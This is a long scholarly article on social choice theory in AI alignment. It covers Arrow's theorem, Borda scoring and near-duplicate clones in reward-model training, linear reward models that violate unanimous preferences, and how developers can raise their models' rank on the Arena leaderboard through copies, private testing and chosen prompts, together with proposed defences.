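The theorem still allows preferences to be combined successfully in particular cases. Suppose that responses differ only in length, and that each voter has an ideal length and likes a response less the further it is from that ideal in either direction. With an odd number of such voters, majority voting always gives a ranking. This result is less useful when responses also differ in tone, accuracy and politics.

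The theorem also assumes that voters supply only rankings. If they instead grade each response on a scale from terrible to excellent, a rule can order the responses by their median grade and meet all of Arrow's requirements, suitably restated. Arrow acknowledged this possibility in a 2012 interview. But the grades have to mean roughly the same thing to everyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when people's standards for each grade can differ widely, grades carry no more information than rankings, and a closely related theorem applies. Developers who reduce annotators' answers to wins and losses can't tell whether grades would have helped.

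The theorem applies less clearly when the voters are ethical principles, as Conitzer and colleagues suggest. The philosopher Susan Hurley argued that a moral criterion, unlike a person, can rank a given set of options in only one way. If so, a rule for combining such criteria would not need to handle every possible profile.

### The case for Borda

Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, argues that voting rules should violate Arrow's condition. His main example uses the same two rankings as the five-voter example, but the groups make up 45 and 55 per cent of the electorate instead of 40 and 60. Critics and defenders of the Borda count therefore agree on how it behaves in this case but disagree about whether that behaviour is a fault.

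Maskin argues that green's position carries information about how strongly a voter prefers red to blue. Ranking red, green, blue suggests a bigger gap between red and blue than ranking red, blue, green. He assumes that the options are *exchangeable*, meaning that an observer who has not yet seen the rankings has no reason to expect any option to be valued differently from the others. For any three levels of utility, red and blue have the highest and lowest if green lies between them, but the highest and middle if green comes last. Under exchangeability, the two cases involve the same levels with the same probabilities, so the average gap between red and blue is larger when green is in between.

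Suppose each voter's three utilities are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. On average the highest is 0.75, the middle one 0.5 and the lowest 0.25. If red wins instead of blue, red's two supporters each expect to gain 0.5, or 1 in total, and blue's three supporters each expect to lose 0.25, or 0.75 in total, so red is the better choice. If red's supporters move green to last place, their expected gain falls to 0.25 each, or 0.5 in total, and blue is better. The Borda count correctly switches from red to blue, but Arrow's condition would forbid the switch.

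The exact match depends on the numbers chosen for this illustration. Maskin's general result shows only that the gap is larger on average, not by how much. The sum also assumes that utilities can be compared between people. Maskin acknowledges that the Borda count implies such a comparison, because one voter's two-place preference cancels two voters' opposing one-place preferences, though he does not mention it in any of his axioms. There must also be a third option, which the Pell Grant example did not have.

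Maskin therefore proposes *modified IIA*, which requires a rule to keep the order of x and y the same across two profiles only if every voter ranks them the same way in both and places the same number of options between them. He proves that the Borda count is the only rule that satisfies this together with a set of milder axioms. These require the rule to accept all profiles, treat voters alike, treat options alike, respond when an option rises on someone's ballot, and not jump when the shares of voters change slightly. They also require that if several separate groups each arrive at the same ranking without ties, its top option also comes top when the groups are combined. Nearly all familiar rules satisfy these other axioms, so modified IIA distinguishes the Borda count from them. The proof assumes a continuum of voters who are never indifferent between options. Maskin leaves open how far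 the result extends to a finite number of voters, or to rules that only pick a winner.

Maskin also claims that modified IIA still prevents *spoilers*, losing candidates whose presence changes who wins. Holliday and Pacuit (2020), in *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections*, dispute this because they define spoilers differently. For Maskin, a spoiler is a candidate who reverses the order of two others by moving from the bottom of every ballot to the top of some. Such a move never changes how many options lie between the other two, so modified IIA rules it out. Holliday and Pacuit consider candidates who enter or leave the election. Green is a spoiler by their definition because blue wins without it and most voters prefer blue to green, but red wins when green enters. Green has this effect from the middle of two ballots and is first on none. Their definition suits AI systems better, because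 developers can add responses or models of any quality.

Holliday and Pacuit propose a different way to relax Arrow's condition. If one option defeats another, it must still do so when other preferences change, unless the change creates or strengthens a majority cycle that involves both options. Together with five other axioms, this condition leads to a rule that elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. For the five voters, that is blue. Weakening Arrow's condition therefore doesn't settle the dispute between red and blue, because one way of weakening it leads to red and another leads to blue.

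### When someone chooses the options in between

Maskin's intensity argument depends on exchangeability. He defends this assumption by saying that a society usually picks its voting rule long before it knows which alternatives the rule will rank. Reward-model training can fit this description quite well. If a language model draws every response to a prompt independently, nobody has reason, before seeing the texts, to expect an annotator to value the first differently from the second or third. On average over many such draws, a response ranked between two others indicates a larger gap in how much the annotator values those two.

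But the argument fails when someone who knows the voters' preferences chooses the options. Suppose the five voters have the following utilities.

| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of red's 2 supporters | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Each of blue's 3 supporters | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Total over all five | 1.50 | 1.25 | 3.70 |

Red's supporters barely care whether they get red or blue, but blue's supporters care a great deal. Without green, blue wins. Someone who wants red to win can add green, which every voter finds slightly worse than red. (Green is a clone of red, a case the next section examines.) This produces the original ballots without anyone lying or changing their opinion of red or blue. The Borda count then picks red, because it gives the gap of 0.1 between red and blue for red's supporters twice the weight of the gap of 0.8 for blue's supporters.

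This can happen without anyone intending it. If a language model writes mostly answers that resemble red, red's supporters will keep ranking options between red and blue, while blue's supporters will rank few there. Exchangeability held before anyone saw the responses, but it fails for these two answers once the model's tendencies are known. On a leaderboard, the companies that supply the alternatives also compete for first place, so the number of models ranked between two others may reflect what those companies decided to enter as much as what voters care about.

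## Clones: what near-duplicate options do to a Borda score

In the five-voter example, green is a *clone* of red because every voter ranks the two next to each other. In *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules*, Tideman (1987) defines a set of clones as two or more options, but not the whole list, such that no voter ranks any option outside the set between them or level with one of them. Voters can still prefer one clone to another, as all five prefer red to green here.

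A rule is *independent of clones* if deleting one member of such a set never changes whether the winner comes from the set, and never changes which outside option wins. The Borda count violates this, since deleting green changes the winner from red to blue. Independence of clones is a much weaker requirement than menu consistency, because it covers only clones rather than every losing option. Some practical voting rules, described in a later section, meet it.

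### Vote-splitting and teaming

Under plurality, clones hurt each other by dividing their supporters' votes, which is called *vote-splitting*. Tideman's example is an election for class treasurer that he won at the age of 12. His class had nominated him and a girl called Michelle. After a quick calculation, he nominated Michelle's best friend, Charlotte. He got 13 votes, Michelle 12 and Charlotte 11. If each girl's supporters ranked the other girl second, then Michelle and Charlotte were clones, and Michelle would have won by 23 to 13 without Charlotte on the ballot.

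Under the Borda count, clones can help each other instead, which is known as *teaming*. Suppose that a share $p$ of the voters prefers red to blue, the rest prefer blue to red, and everyone ranks $k$ inferior clones directly below red. A supporter of red gives red $k+1$ points and blue none. A supporter of blue gives blue $k+1$ points, but still gives red $k$, one for each clone. Averaged over all voters, red scores $k+p$ and blue scores $(1-p)(k+1)$, so red wins whenever

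$$p > \frac{1}{k+2}.$$

Red needs support from half the voters to win if there are no clones, a third if there is one, and a tenth if there are eight. This is why 40 per cent is enough in the five-voter example, which has one clone. With eight clones and 15 per cent support, red wins 91 per cent of its comparisons and blue wins 85 per cent.

Blue's side can respond by adding clones too. If blue has $j$ inferior clones, red wins when $p(k+1) > (1-p)(j+1)$, as if each voter had one vote for every option on their side. One clone each restores majority rule, but a side that stops adding clones while the other continues will need a growing share of the voters to win.

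So far every voter has agreed that the clones are worse than red. Suppose instead that red wins a share $q$ of its comparisons with each clone. The condition becomes

$$p > \frac{1+k(1-q)}{k+2}.$$

With eight clones and $q = 0.9$, red needs 18 per cent of the voters. At $q = 0.6$ it needs 42 per cent, and at $q = 0.5$ it needs half, however many clones there are. Teaming therefore depends on clones that voters consistently recognise as inferior, such as the same answer with a spelling mistake. A clone that is just as good gives the original no advantage over its rival on average, although one of several equal copies may still come out ahead by luck (discussed in the section on leaderboards).

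### Duplicates that change other contests

Exact duplicates can still change a Borda result by reordering two other options. Suppose A beats B in 40 per cent of comparisons, A beats C in 75 per cent, and B beats C in 60 per cent. B is the Condorcet winner, and it also leads A by 1.20 to 1.15 when each option's win rates are added up. Adding a second copy of C puts A ahead of B, by 1.90 to 1.80.

| | Wins with one C | Added by the second C | Wins with two Cs |
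|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 + 0.75 = 1.15 | 0.75 | 1.90 |
| B | 0.60 + 0.60 = 1.20 | 0.60 | 1.80 |

Adding a copy of C moves A ahead, even though nobody's opinion has changed and C has little chance of winning either way. A gains because it does better against C than B does, and that comparison now counts twice. Anyone who wants A to win can therefore help it by copying an option that A beats easily and B does not.

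Tideman shows that the Borda count violates his independence of clones criterion with an example in which 48 voters rank five candidates. Candidates v and w are clones, and so are y and z. With all five on the ballot, y wins, but without w, x wins. Adding w helps y, which comfortably beats both v and w, and hurts x, which loses heavily to both. An option can thus do worse under a voting rule because an opponent that beats it has near-duplicates on the ballot. This can happen unintentionally in reward-model training, because language models tend to repeat one answer in many wordings.

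### Approximate clones

Procaccia and colleagues adapted Tideman's idea to this setting, where exact copies are rare. They consider two responses *approximate clones* if they are close by some distance measure and every annotator values them almost equally. For text, a natural choice is the distance between *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a language model assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar lists. Replacing an adjective with a synonym would usually produce an approximate clone.

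A training method is *robust to approximate clones* if, for any chosen tolerance, adding a close enough copy of a response changes no existing score by more than that tolerance and gives the copy almost the same score as the original. The definition assumes the data reflect the population's true win rates. When data are scarce, comparisons with a copy give information about the original, so the scores should change.

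Procaccia and colleagues proved that standard reward-model training is not robust to near-duplicate responses. Their counterexample has three types of annotator, who make up 40, 30 and 30 per cent of the population. Response A beats B in 64 per cent of comparisons, B beats C in 64 per cent, and C beats A in 55 per cent. Adding up each response's win rates against the other two puts A first, with 1.09 to B's 1.00. An exact duplicate of C adds 0.45 to A's total and 0.64 to B's, which puts B ahead by 1.64 to 1.54. The majorities form a cycle, so neither result is obviously correct, but a copy that adds no information should not decide between them.

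A developer can merge the data for exact duplicates before training. Near-duplicates are harder, because any cut-off for what counts as the same response would make the scores jump when a response crossed it. Procaccia and colleagues instead give every response a weight. They assign each point in the space of all possible responses to the nearest response in the dataset. This divides the space into regions called *Voronoi cells*, and a response's weight is its cell's share of the whole space. Training then multiplies the loss from each pair of responses by the product of their weights.

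Their illustration uses a square with sides of length 1 and responses at three of its corners.

| Position of response | Weight before copying | Weight after copying |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
| (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| (0.9, 1), the copy | – | 0.395 |

The copy takes nearly all of the original's weight because it faces the open part of the square. The important quantity is their total weight, which rises only from 0.375 to 0.42. This increase shrinks towards zero as the copy moves closer to the original. The weighted method ranks responses by average win rate, counting each opponent in proportion to its weight. Procaccia and colleagues proved that the method is robust. If the responses are spread evenly through the space, all the weights are equal and the method gives the same scores as ordinary training.

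### Describing Paris

Procaccia and colleagues tested both methods on the prompt "Describe Paris". They used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to write descriptions that focused on food, art or romance, and to simulate the annotators.

| Share of annotators | Really like | Mildly interested in | Very uninterested in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Romance | Art | Food |
| 30% | Food | Romance | Art |
| 30% | Art | Food | Romance |

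They built two datasets of 1,000 comparisons each. For the first, they drew each pair's topics at random from the three topics. For the second, they added "restaurants" as a fourth topic, so about half the descriptions were in effect about food. They then trained small neural networks on embeddings of the descriptions and averaged the results over 20 runs.

If the simulated annotators follow their instructions, romance beats art by 70 to 30, art beats food by 70 to 30, and food beats romance by 60 to 40. Summing each topic's win shares puts romance ahead of art by 1.1 to 1.0. Adding a second food topic should put art ahead by 1.7 to 1.5. As predicted, standard training gave romance the highest average score in the first dataset and art the highest in the second. With weighted training, the scores barely moved and romance stayed on top.

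The experiment is useful because it goes beyond the theorem's assumptions. The proof assumes many comparisons of every pair, but in the experiment each description appeared in only one comparison, and the networks had to generalise from one description to another. However, no humans took part, and the population closely follows the one in the proof, which was designed to make the winner change. Procaccia and colleagues say that the study does not show how common clones are in practice. They also doubt that an ordinary request to describe Paris would produce answers that divide so neatly by topic.

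### Who decides what counts as close

The guarantee assumes that responses with similar embeddings have similar value to every annotator. Inserting "not" into a sentence can reverse its meaning but may hardly change its embedding. Conversely, someone who wants to evade the weighting could reword an answer heavily, so that its embedding is far from the original's but readers value it the same.

The assumption also excludes the kind of clone in the five-voter example. The theory treats choices as partly random, so annotators who value two responses almost equally choose each about half the time, whereas all five voters choose red over green. Suppose blue has half the total weight, and red and its clones share the other half equally. With one clone, red needs more than 37.5 per cent of the voters to beat blue, compared with a third under ordinary Borda. With eight clones the threshold is 28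 per cent instead of 10, and it never falls below 25 however many clones are added. So the weighting limits teaming when voters consistently notice a small flaw, but red still wins the original example, where it has 40 per cent of the voters.

The same problem arises when someone is unsure which moral theory is correct. For theories that only rank options, without specifying how much better one is than another, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) propose in *Moral Uncertainty* using the Borda count, treating each theory as a voter weighted by the person's confidence in it. An obvious objection is that the list of options depends partly on how they are described. Suppose someone is 40 per cent confident in a theory that favours donating some money and 60 per cent confident in one that favours keeping it. Keeping it wins. But if "donate" is split into "donate by card" and "donate by cheque",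 and both theories rank the card just above the cheque because a cheque costs more to process, the rankings match those in the five-voter example and donating by card wins.

MacAskill's solution is to give each option a *measure*, which is the size of the part it occupies in the space of options. In the interview *Will MacAskill on normative uncertainty*, his example is that "drinking tea tomorrow" covers more of that space than drinking tea with his left hand at 3pm. An option's score under each theory is then the total measure of the options below it minus the total measure of those above it. Splitting an option leaves its total measure unchanged, so it cannot affect how two other options rank against each other. It can still help the better of the two options the split creates. If donating and keeping have equal measures, and the two ways of donating share theirs equally, the threshold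 for donating by card is again 37.5 per cent, so the split still changes the decision at 40 per cent confidence.

Someone has to choose the measure, and it is unclear that any choice is natural. For example, the measure could give donating as much of the space as keeping, or less because there are fewer ways to donate. If it counts the ways of doing something, a moral decision could depend on how many payment methods a charity accepts.

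Reward-model developers have to make a similar choice. Procaccia and colleagues first took the whole unit cube in embedding space as the set of possible responses, but noted that much of it may not correspond to any reasonable answer. They then tried a region closer to the observed responses, and romance again came first in both datasets. This is reassuring for their example, but they tested only two regions and one embedding model. Whoever picks the embedding and the region decides how much each response counts as an opponent. A response far from all the others gets a large weight regardless of its quality, so an operator or contributor could still influence the ranking by adding distinctive options instead of copies.

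Nehring (2018), in *Ordinally Efficient and Reliable Social Choice*, also criticises the Borda count for being far too sensitive to clones and to options that everyone considers inferior. He proposes weights that depend on the voters' preferences instead of an outside measure of distance. For example, each option could count as an opponent in proportion to its share of first places. In the five-voter example, green has no first places, so it gets zero weight and blue wins. No one has to judge how similar red and green are, but voters gain a new way to influence the result, because their ballots now determine the weights as well as the scores. A developer who collects only pairwise choices would also have to estimate the first places.

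### When a reward model defies a unanimous vote

If every voter prefers x to y, the Borda count ranks x above y no matter which clones are added. Any voter who ranks y above a third option also ranks x above it, so x wins at least as often as y against every other option, and x wins every comparison with y. A reward model that can give each response any score therefore ranks x above y too. Real reward models can't assign scores this freely, and near-duplicates can make them violate even a unanimous preference.

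In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study *linear* reward models, which score each response by a weighted sum of its features. Training can adjust only the weights. They assume that each voter also judges responses by a weighted sum of the same features. They prove that minimising the Bradley–Terry loss, or any of a broad class of similar losses, can produce a model that ranks a response below one that every voter considers worse. Their proof uses three responses and a slightly altered copy of each. In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) point out an incorrect value in the proof, but say that the result holds once it is corrected.

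An example with four responses is enough to show the problem. Suppose the responses have only two features, detail and accuracy, both measured relative to response C. Three of the four voters want more of both and value accuracy three times as much as detail. The fourth cares only about having less detail. Someone then makes C very slightly shorter and more accurate.

| Answer | Detail | Accuracy | Value to each of 3 voters | Value to the fourth | Fitted score |
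|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 5 | −2 | 1.40 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 4 | −1 | 0.84 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C, revised | −0.01 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.01 | −0.004 |

All four voters prefer the revised version of C to the original. But when every voter compares every pair, training gives the reward model a weight of about 0.56 on detail and 0.28 on accuracy. The revision loses more from its lower detail than it gains from its higher accuracy, so the model scores it below the original.

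The two versions are so similar that a model with moderate weights predicts a nearly even split between them. Ranking them in the wrong order therefore adds almost nothing to the loss, and the comparisons between very different answers determine the weights. If the voters agreed about everything, training could keep increasing the weights until even this small difference mattered. Disagreement prevents that, because a model with large weights gives the dissenters' choices a very low probability, which raises the loss. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, compare this limit to a budget, which training uses mainly for the most common kinds of comparison and for pairs whose features differ most.

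A gap of 0.004 matters little for these two answers, but the model applies the same weights to every answer it scores. If a new answer has 1 unit less detail than another and half a unit more accuracy, all four voters prefer it, but the reward model scores it 0.42 lower. The near-duplicates are the part of the training data that shows the right trade-off, but getting that trade-off wrong on them barely increases the loss.

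More flexible models don't necessarily avoid this failure. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that it can occur when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a small neural network with a single hidden layer of fixed size and suitable limits on its parameters. Two features and three voters suffice in both cases, though the counterexamples use more responses as the model becomes more flexible. For polynomials of degree $d$, the counterexamples use $d(d+1)+2$ responses, which is 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture, but have not proved, that the result extends to transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.

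Nasipuri and colleagues provide some evidence from human rankings collected for the Habermas Machine, in which each member of a five-person group ranked four statements written by a language model. They sampled 500 of these votes, turned each statement into 768 features with an existing embedding model, and fitted a linear reward by the Bradley–Terry method. The fitted reward reversed 2.24 per cent of the pairs on which all five people agreed and 22.71 per cent of those on which only a majority agreed. An alternative method designed to reduce such reversals cut these figures to 0.44 and 1.72 per cent.

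Linear rewards can therefore violate real unanimous preferences, and most of these violations were avoidable with the same features. The violation rate in commercial reward models could be quite different, since developers usually train the features along with the weights. Nasipuri and colleagues counted reversals among the pairs used for fitting, so the improvement may be smaller on new statements.

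### Changing the rule or changing the data

Training on majority choices alone, which Xiao and colleagues recommend, does not guarantee unanimity when rewards must be linear. Ge and colleagues prove that every linear rule that uses only the direction of each majority can violate unanimity. Such a rule treats a unanimous preference the same as a bare majority, so when no linear reward can satisfy all the majorities, it may go against a unanimous one.

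Their alternative fills the ranking from the top. At each position it places the response with the most majority victories, provided that some linear reward could produce the ranking so far while respecting every unanimous preference. This guarantees unanimity, and it reproduces the majority ranking whenever a linear reward can express it. The method relies on each voter's ranking being linear in the features, and it returns nothing if no linear reward respects all the unanimous preferences. Nasipuri and colleagues avoid this by allowing a separate correction to each response's score and keeping the total correction small. But a correction for one response doesn't help score another, so the model a developer can use on new responses may still violate unanimity.

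Hollender and Kraiczy keep ordinary training and change the comparisons. They represent each comparison as an arrow, given by the difference between the two responses' features. For linear rewards, they prove that training respects every unanimous preference if the arrows cover all directions evenly and have equal lengths, and at least two voters have different priorities. This holds even for pairs of responses that never appeared in the data. They also construct a case with two groups of voters in which the arrows cover all directions evenly, but their unequal lengths cause training to violate a unanimous preference.

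The developer can easily equalise the lengths by dividing each difference by its length before computing the loss. In the four-answer example, this alone makes the reward model rank the revised version of C above the original, because that comparison now counts as much as any other. The new weights are about −0.1 on detail and 2.5 on accuracy. But the model now ranks B above A, although three of the four voters prefer A.

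Covering all directions equally is harder. Developers can give more weight to comparisons in rare directions, but if the data contain no comparisons in a direction, they have to collect some. With hundreds of features, even coverage would take a very large number of comparisons, and Hollender and Kraiczy leave open how many would be enough. They present the uniform case as an idealised one that data design could aim for.

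Even with perfectly uniform data, the reward model may not follow majorities, and Hollender and Kraiczy question whether it should. If 51 per cent of voters have one set of priorities and 49 per cent another, following every majority means adopting the first set entirely, and a shift of two percentage points would replace it with the second. They suggest that a compromise would be better for many applications. They also argue that unanimity matters most when the voters are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, because a large group of people will rarely all agree on a comparison.

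## Model leaderboards: added entrants, insincere votes and chosen prompts

Arena fits Bradley–Terry scores to its visitors' votes, so its ranking would match the Borda count if visitors compared every pair of models equally often. In practice the match is only approximate, but a model's position still depends on which other models have entered, and the companies that enter models want to rank first.

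### Small gaps between models

Arena scales its scores so that a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, and a 100-point lead means winning 64 per cent of the votes. The gaps near the top are much smaller. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, report that the top model had a 58 per cent win rate against the model in twentieth place. That is a lead of about 56 points, or about three points per place. Luck can easily shift a score by more than the gap between neighbouring places, since a model with 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents has a typical random error of about 6 points, or two places.

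Arena publishes a confidence interval for each score, but when Hays and colleagues wrote, it did not allow ties in the ranking, so even a difference that could easily be luck put one model above another. Developers care about these rankings because customers and investors do. Developers also compete within categories, such as models below a certain price or *open-weight* models, which anyone can download. In 2025, OpenAI entered open-weight models that were clearly weaker than its flagship, which would make little sense if only first place overall mattered.

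### Strategic candidacy

*Strategic candidacy* means entering, copying or withdrawing alternatives to change the result. The idea comes from the study of elections. In a 1998 draft, Dutta and colleagues describe three parties competing under plurality. Party A has the most first preferences, but party B drops out so that its supporters will elect party C.

Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton (2001), in *Strategic Candidacy and Voting Procedures*, asked whether any voting rule could prevent this. Their theorem covers rules that pick one winner using only the voters' rankings of the candidates who run. In its simplest version, there are at least three potential candidates, who do not vote and who each most want to win themselves. The rule must satisfy two conditions:

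- If every voter ranks the same candidate first among those running, that candidate wins.
- When all the candidates run, none of them would prefer to have withdrawn. A rule with this property is *candidate stable*.

Only a dictatorial rule satisfies both. One voter's favourite wins whenever all the candidates run, or all but one.

Under any rule that decides two-candidate elections by majority, the three-colour cycle allows a losing candidate to change the winner by withdrawing. If red wins when all three run, blue can withdraw, and green then beats red. Blue benefits from doing this if it prefers green to red. The same problem arises whichever colour wins.

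*Candidate Stability and Nonbinary Social Choice* (Ehlers and Weymark, 2001) gives a short proof that connects the theorem to Arrow's. Because the rule doesn't take the candidates' preferences into account, if a losing candidate's withdrawal would ever change the winner, that candidate could have preferences that make withdrawing worthwhile. A candidate-stable rule must therefore keep the same winner when any one loser leaves the full list. This is menu consistency applied only to the full list, and an extension of Arrow's theorem shows that even this limited form requires a dictator.

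The theorem establishes that the opportunity exists for some preferences, but not that it is common. It also treats each candidate as independent, while a developer with several models is more like a party choosing which of its members will stand. *Strategic Candidacy Equilibria for Common Voting Rules* (Lang, Maudet and colleagues, 2025) shows that under the Copeland rule with an odd number of voters, there is always a set of entrants that elects the same winner as the full field and that no single candidate would gain by joining or leaving. Most scoring rules, the family that includes the Borda count, cannot guarantee this once there are four candidates. Even the Copeland rule does not guarantee stability when several candidates act together, as one developer's models can.

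### Copies as lottery tickets

*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a March 2025 test on the live site that entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, without telling Arena that they were the same. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* (LMArena is Arena's former name) correctly points out that the confidence intervals overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. With intervals of about 20 points either way, two identical models should differ by about 12 points on average. But a developer that enters several copies can benefit from this noise if only its best score matters.

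Hays and colleagues prove that entering copies of a model can be advantageous even when the Bradley–Terry model describes the votes perfectly and all voters have the same tastes. In that case there is one correct ranking, and Arena would find it with unlimited votes, whether or not there were copies. But votes are limited, so the estimated ranking is noisy and each copy is another chance to rank highly by luck. They call this the *lottery-ticket effect*. It differs from teaming, which depends on voters consistently preferring the original to its copies.

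A copy also gives every other model a new opponent, which can help or hurt the original. Hays and colleagues prove that the lottery-ticket effect is the larger of the two when there are enough models and enough votes per pair. Under those conditions, a developer gains from adding another copy of any model that has a real chance of coming first in a category the developer cares about, unless the developer is already almost certain to win that category.

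In their simplest example, $n$ developers each have one model, and all the models are equally good. Each developer comes first with probability $1/n$. If one of them enters $k$ copies instead of one, its chance rises to

$$\frac{k}{k+n-1}.$$

If ten developers have equally good models and each enters one, each has a 10 per cent chance of ranking first. If one developer enters two copies while the others enter one model each, its chance rises to 18 per cent, or to 53 per cent with ten copies. If all ten developers enter ten copies, each again has a 10 per cent chance, but Arena has to spread its votes over 100 models. With the same total number of votes, each model gets a tenth as many, and the random errors are about three times as large.

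Hays and colleagues also simulated copying on Arena's larger leaderboards. They treated the published scores of 1 January 2026 as the models' true quality, added up to five copies of one model at a time, and drew new votes at random. Some models rose seven or more places with a single copy. Gains were largest on the Coding, Expert and Multiturn leaderboards, which average fewer than 30 votes per pair of models, and smaller on the main Text leaderboard. Models in crowded parts of the ranking gained most, while the very best and very worst gained little.

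### You-Rank-We-Rank

A developer can disguise a copy of a model by making small changes to it, so Arena may fail to detect it. Hays and colleagues propose *You-Rank-We-Rank*, which does not require Arena to know which models are copies. Each developer ranks its own models in advance, and Arena fits the scores as usual. If a model then scores higher than one its developer ranked above it, Arena lowers the higher score.

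Suppose Cohere had entered its two copies under this rule. If it had ranked the luckier copy first, the scores would have stayed at 1069 and 1052. If it had ranked the other copy first, Arena would have lowered the 1069 to 1052. Cohere could not have known which copy would be lucky, so its best score would have been 1060.5 on average, the same as with a single copy. Under the current rule, its best score is 1069 either way.

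In the simulations, the rule removed nearly all the gain from copying, although some models in the middle of the ranking could still rise by up to about two places because of the new opponent. The rule also made the overall ranking more accurate, except when developers made many mistakes in ranking their own models.

The main weakness is that the proof assumes developers submit all their models and rankings at once, but models join a real leaderboard continuously. A developer could enter a copy, wait for its score, and then enter another one ranked above it, repeating this until a copy scored high by chance. Each new copy would be at the top of the developer's ranking, so the rule would never lower its score. Hays and colleagues acknowledge this problem and leave it unsolved.

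Developers may also have a reason to rank their models dishonestly. Suppose a company has a closed model and a slightly weaker open-weight model that could win the open-weight category. If it ranks the closed model first and that model scores low by chance, the open-weight model's score falls too. Ranking the open-weight model first avoids this but pulls the closed model's score down to the weaker model's level, however many votes Arena collects. One solution is to apply the correction separately within each category, though two models could then appear in different orders on different leaderboards. Another is to ignore the developer's ranking once there are enough votes to tell two models apart, which also helps when a developer ranks them wrongly by mistake.

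### Private testing

Hays and colleagues assume that every copy appears publicly. Arena's private tests instead let a developer publish only the best of several variants. In a sample of battles from January to March 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion* identified 27 private variants from Meta shortly before the release of its Llama 4 models, and ten from Google. Including Arena's separate leaderboard for vision models brings Meta's total to 43. This is good evidence that developers test many variants, but it does not show how much Meta gained, because the variants' scores are not public. Developers also have ordinary reasons to test several versions of a model.

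*The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates the gain by simulation, but gives two figures that are hard to reconcile, about 100 points from 10 variants and about 50 points from 20. LMArena objects that these numbers depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differ. It estimates the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says the effect fades as new votes come in.

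The disagreement is partly about what counts as a gain. If the variants differ in quality, choosing the best one finds a model that voters prefer, and that part of the gain will last. *The Leaderboard Illusion* also tested two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B on the live site. They scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. LMArena considers it a benefit that developers can find their best model this way. But if only some developers test several variants, a company with weaker models on average can outrank a company that entered a single model without testing alternatives.

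LMArena's figure seems to measure only luck, but 11 points would still raise a model nearly four places if models were three points apart. LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes. If the 3,000 earlier votes still counted, an 11-point advantage would have shrunk only to about 7 points by then.

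Entering more variants also gives a developer more of the prompts that visitors write. With one variant, the researchers collected 5.9 per cent of the prompts, and with three they collected 19.4 per cent. When they then trained a model on different mixtures of data, raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70 per cent increased its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an AI judge, so the result does not show that the model would rise on Arena itself.

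The two sides also disagree about access. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found no private models from academic laboratories and concluded that only some developers knew about private testing. LMArena says it published its policy in March 2024 and that any developer can submit as many variants as capacity allows. Both sides have an interest in the dispute. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they began the study after its model seemed to appear in too few battles. They recommend that LMArena permanently publish every score, including private test scores, and limit each developer to perhaps three variants at a time.

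### Three manipulations on archived votes

Fleisig and colleagues tested how far someone could raise a model on the leaderboard by adding other models, voting insincerely or choosing prompts. They tried this for each of 55 models, using an archive of about 100,000 Arena votes.

| Manipulation | Addition to the archive | Largest gain | Models that rose more than 10 places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insincere votes, recalculating the ranking each time | Up to 10,000 votes | 20 places | 23 |
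| Insincere votes, following a simple rule | Up to 10,000 votes | 15 places | 21 |
| Added models | 10 copies of one existing model | 15 places | – |
| Chosen prompts | Up to 10,000 votes in one language | 15 places | – |
| Added models and chosen prompts | Both of the above | 45 places | 9 |

Adding models usually raised a model's rank by one to seven places. Even when Fleisig and colleagues combined added models with chosen prompts, only nine models rose more than ten places. The easiest models to move were generally those scoring just below a cluster of other models, as in the simulations by Hays and colleagues.

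### Added models

To raise a target model's rank, Fleisig and colleagues added copies of a different model. Copying option C can move A ahead of B if A does better against C than B does, as described in the section on clones. For each target, the researchers searched the other models for the one whose copies would help it most. The model in 19th place rose to 4th this way.

Hays and colleagues found that a new opponent has little effect on the other models' relative scores, but they assumed that the Bradley–Terry model is correct. In real votes, one model may do unusually well against another for reasons that a single score cannot capture. That explains part of the difference, but luck may explain some of it too. The archive averages only about 67 votes per pair, so a typical win rate has a random error of about 6 percentage points. Fleisig and colleagues gave each copy the same record as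 the original, which repeats any lucky results ten times. A real copy would collect new votes, so some of the advantage would probably disappear.

Existing models already have a smaller effect of this kind. Fleisig and colleagues removed one family of models at a time and recalculated the ranking of the rest. A family's presence moved some other models up or down by one to four places. Anthropic's Claude models had the strongest effect, probably because one of them had taken part in more battles than any other model. Removing the same number of battles at random accounted for some of these shifts but not all. So irrelevant alternatives affect the order of other models on Arena, although this does not mean anyone entered them for that purpose.

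### Harmonic weighting

Fleisig and colleagues adapted the *harmonic* Borda count to make added models less effective. This rule gives a voter's first choice 1 point, the second 1/2, the third 1/3, and so on. Two options near the bottom of a ballot get almost the same score, so placing extra options between them changes little.

Arena's voters do not submit full rankings, so the adapted version first ranks the models by how many others they beat head to head. It then gives more weight to wins by highly ranked models. In the preferred setting, a win by the model at rank $r$ has weight $0.25 + 0.75/r$, so a win by the top model counts as 1 and a win by the tenth-ranked model counts as 0.325.

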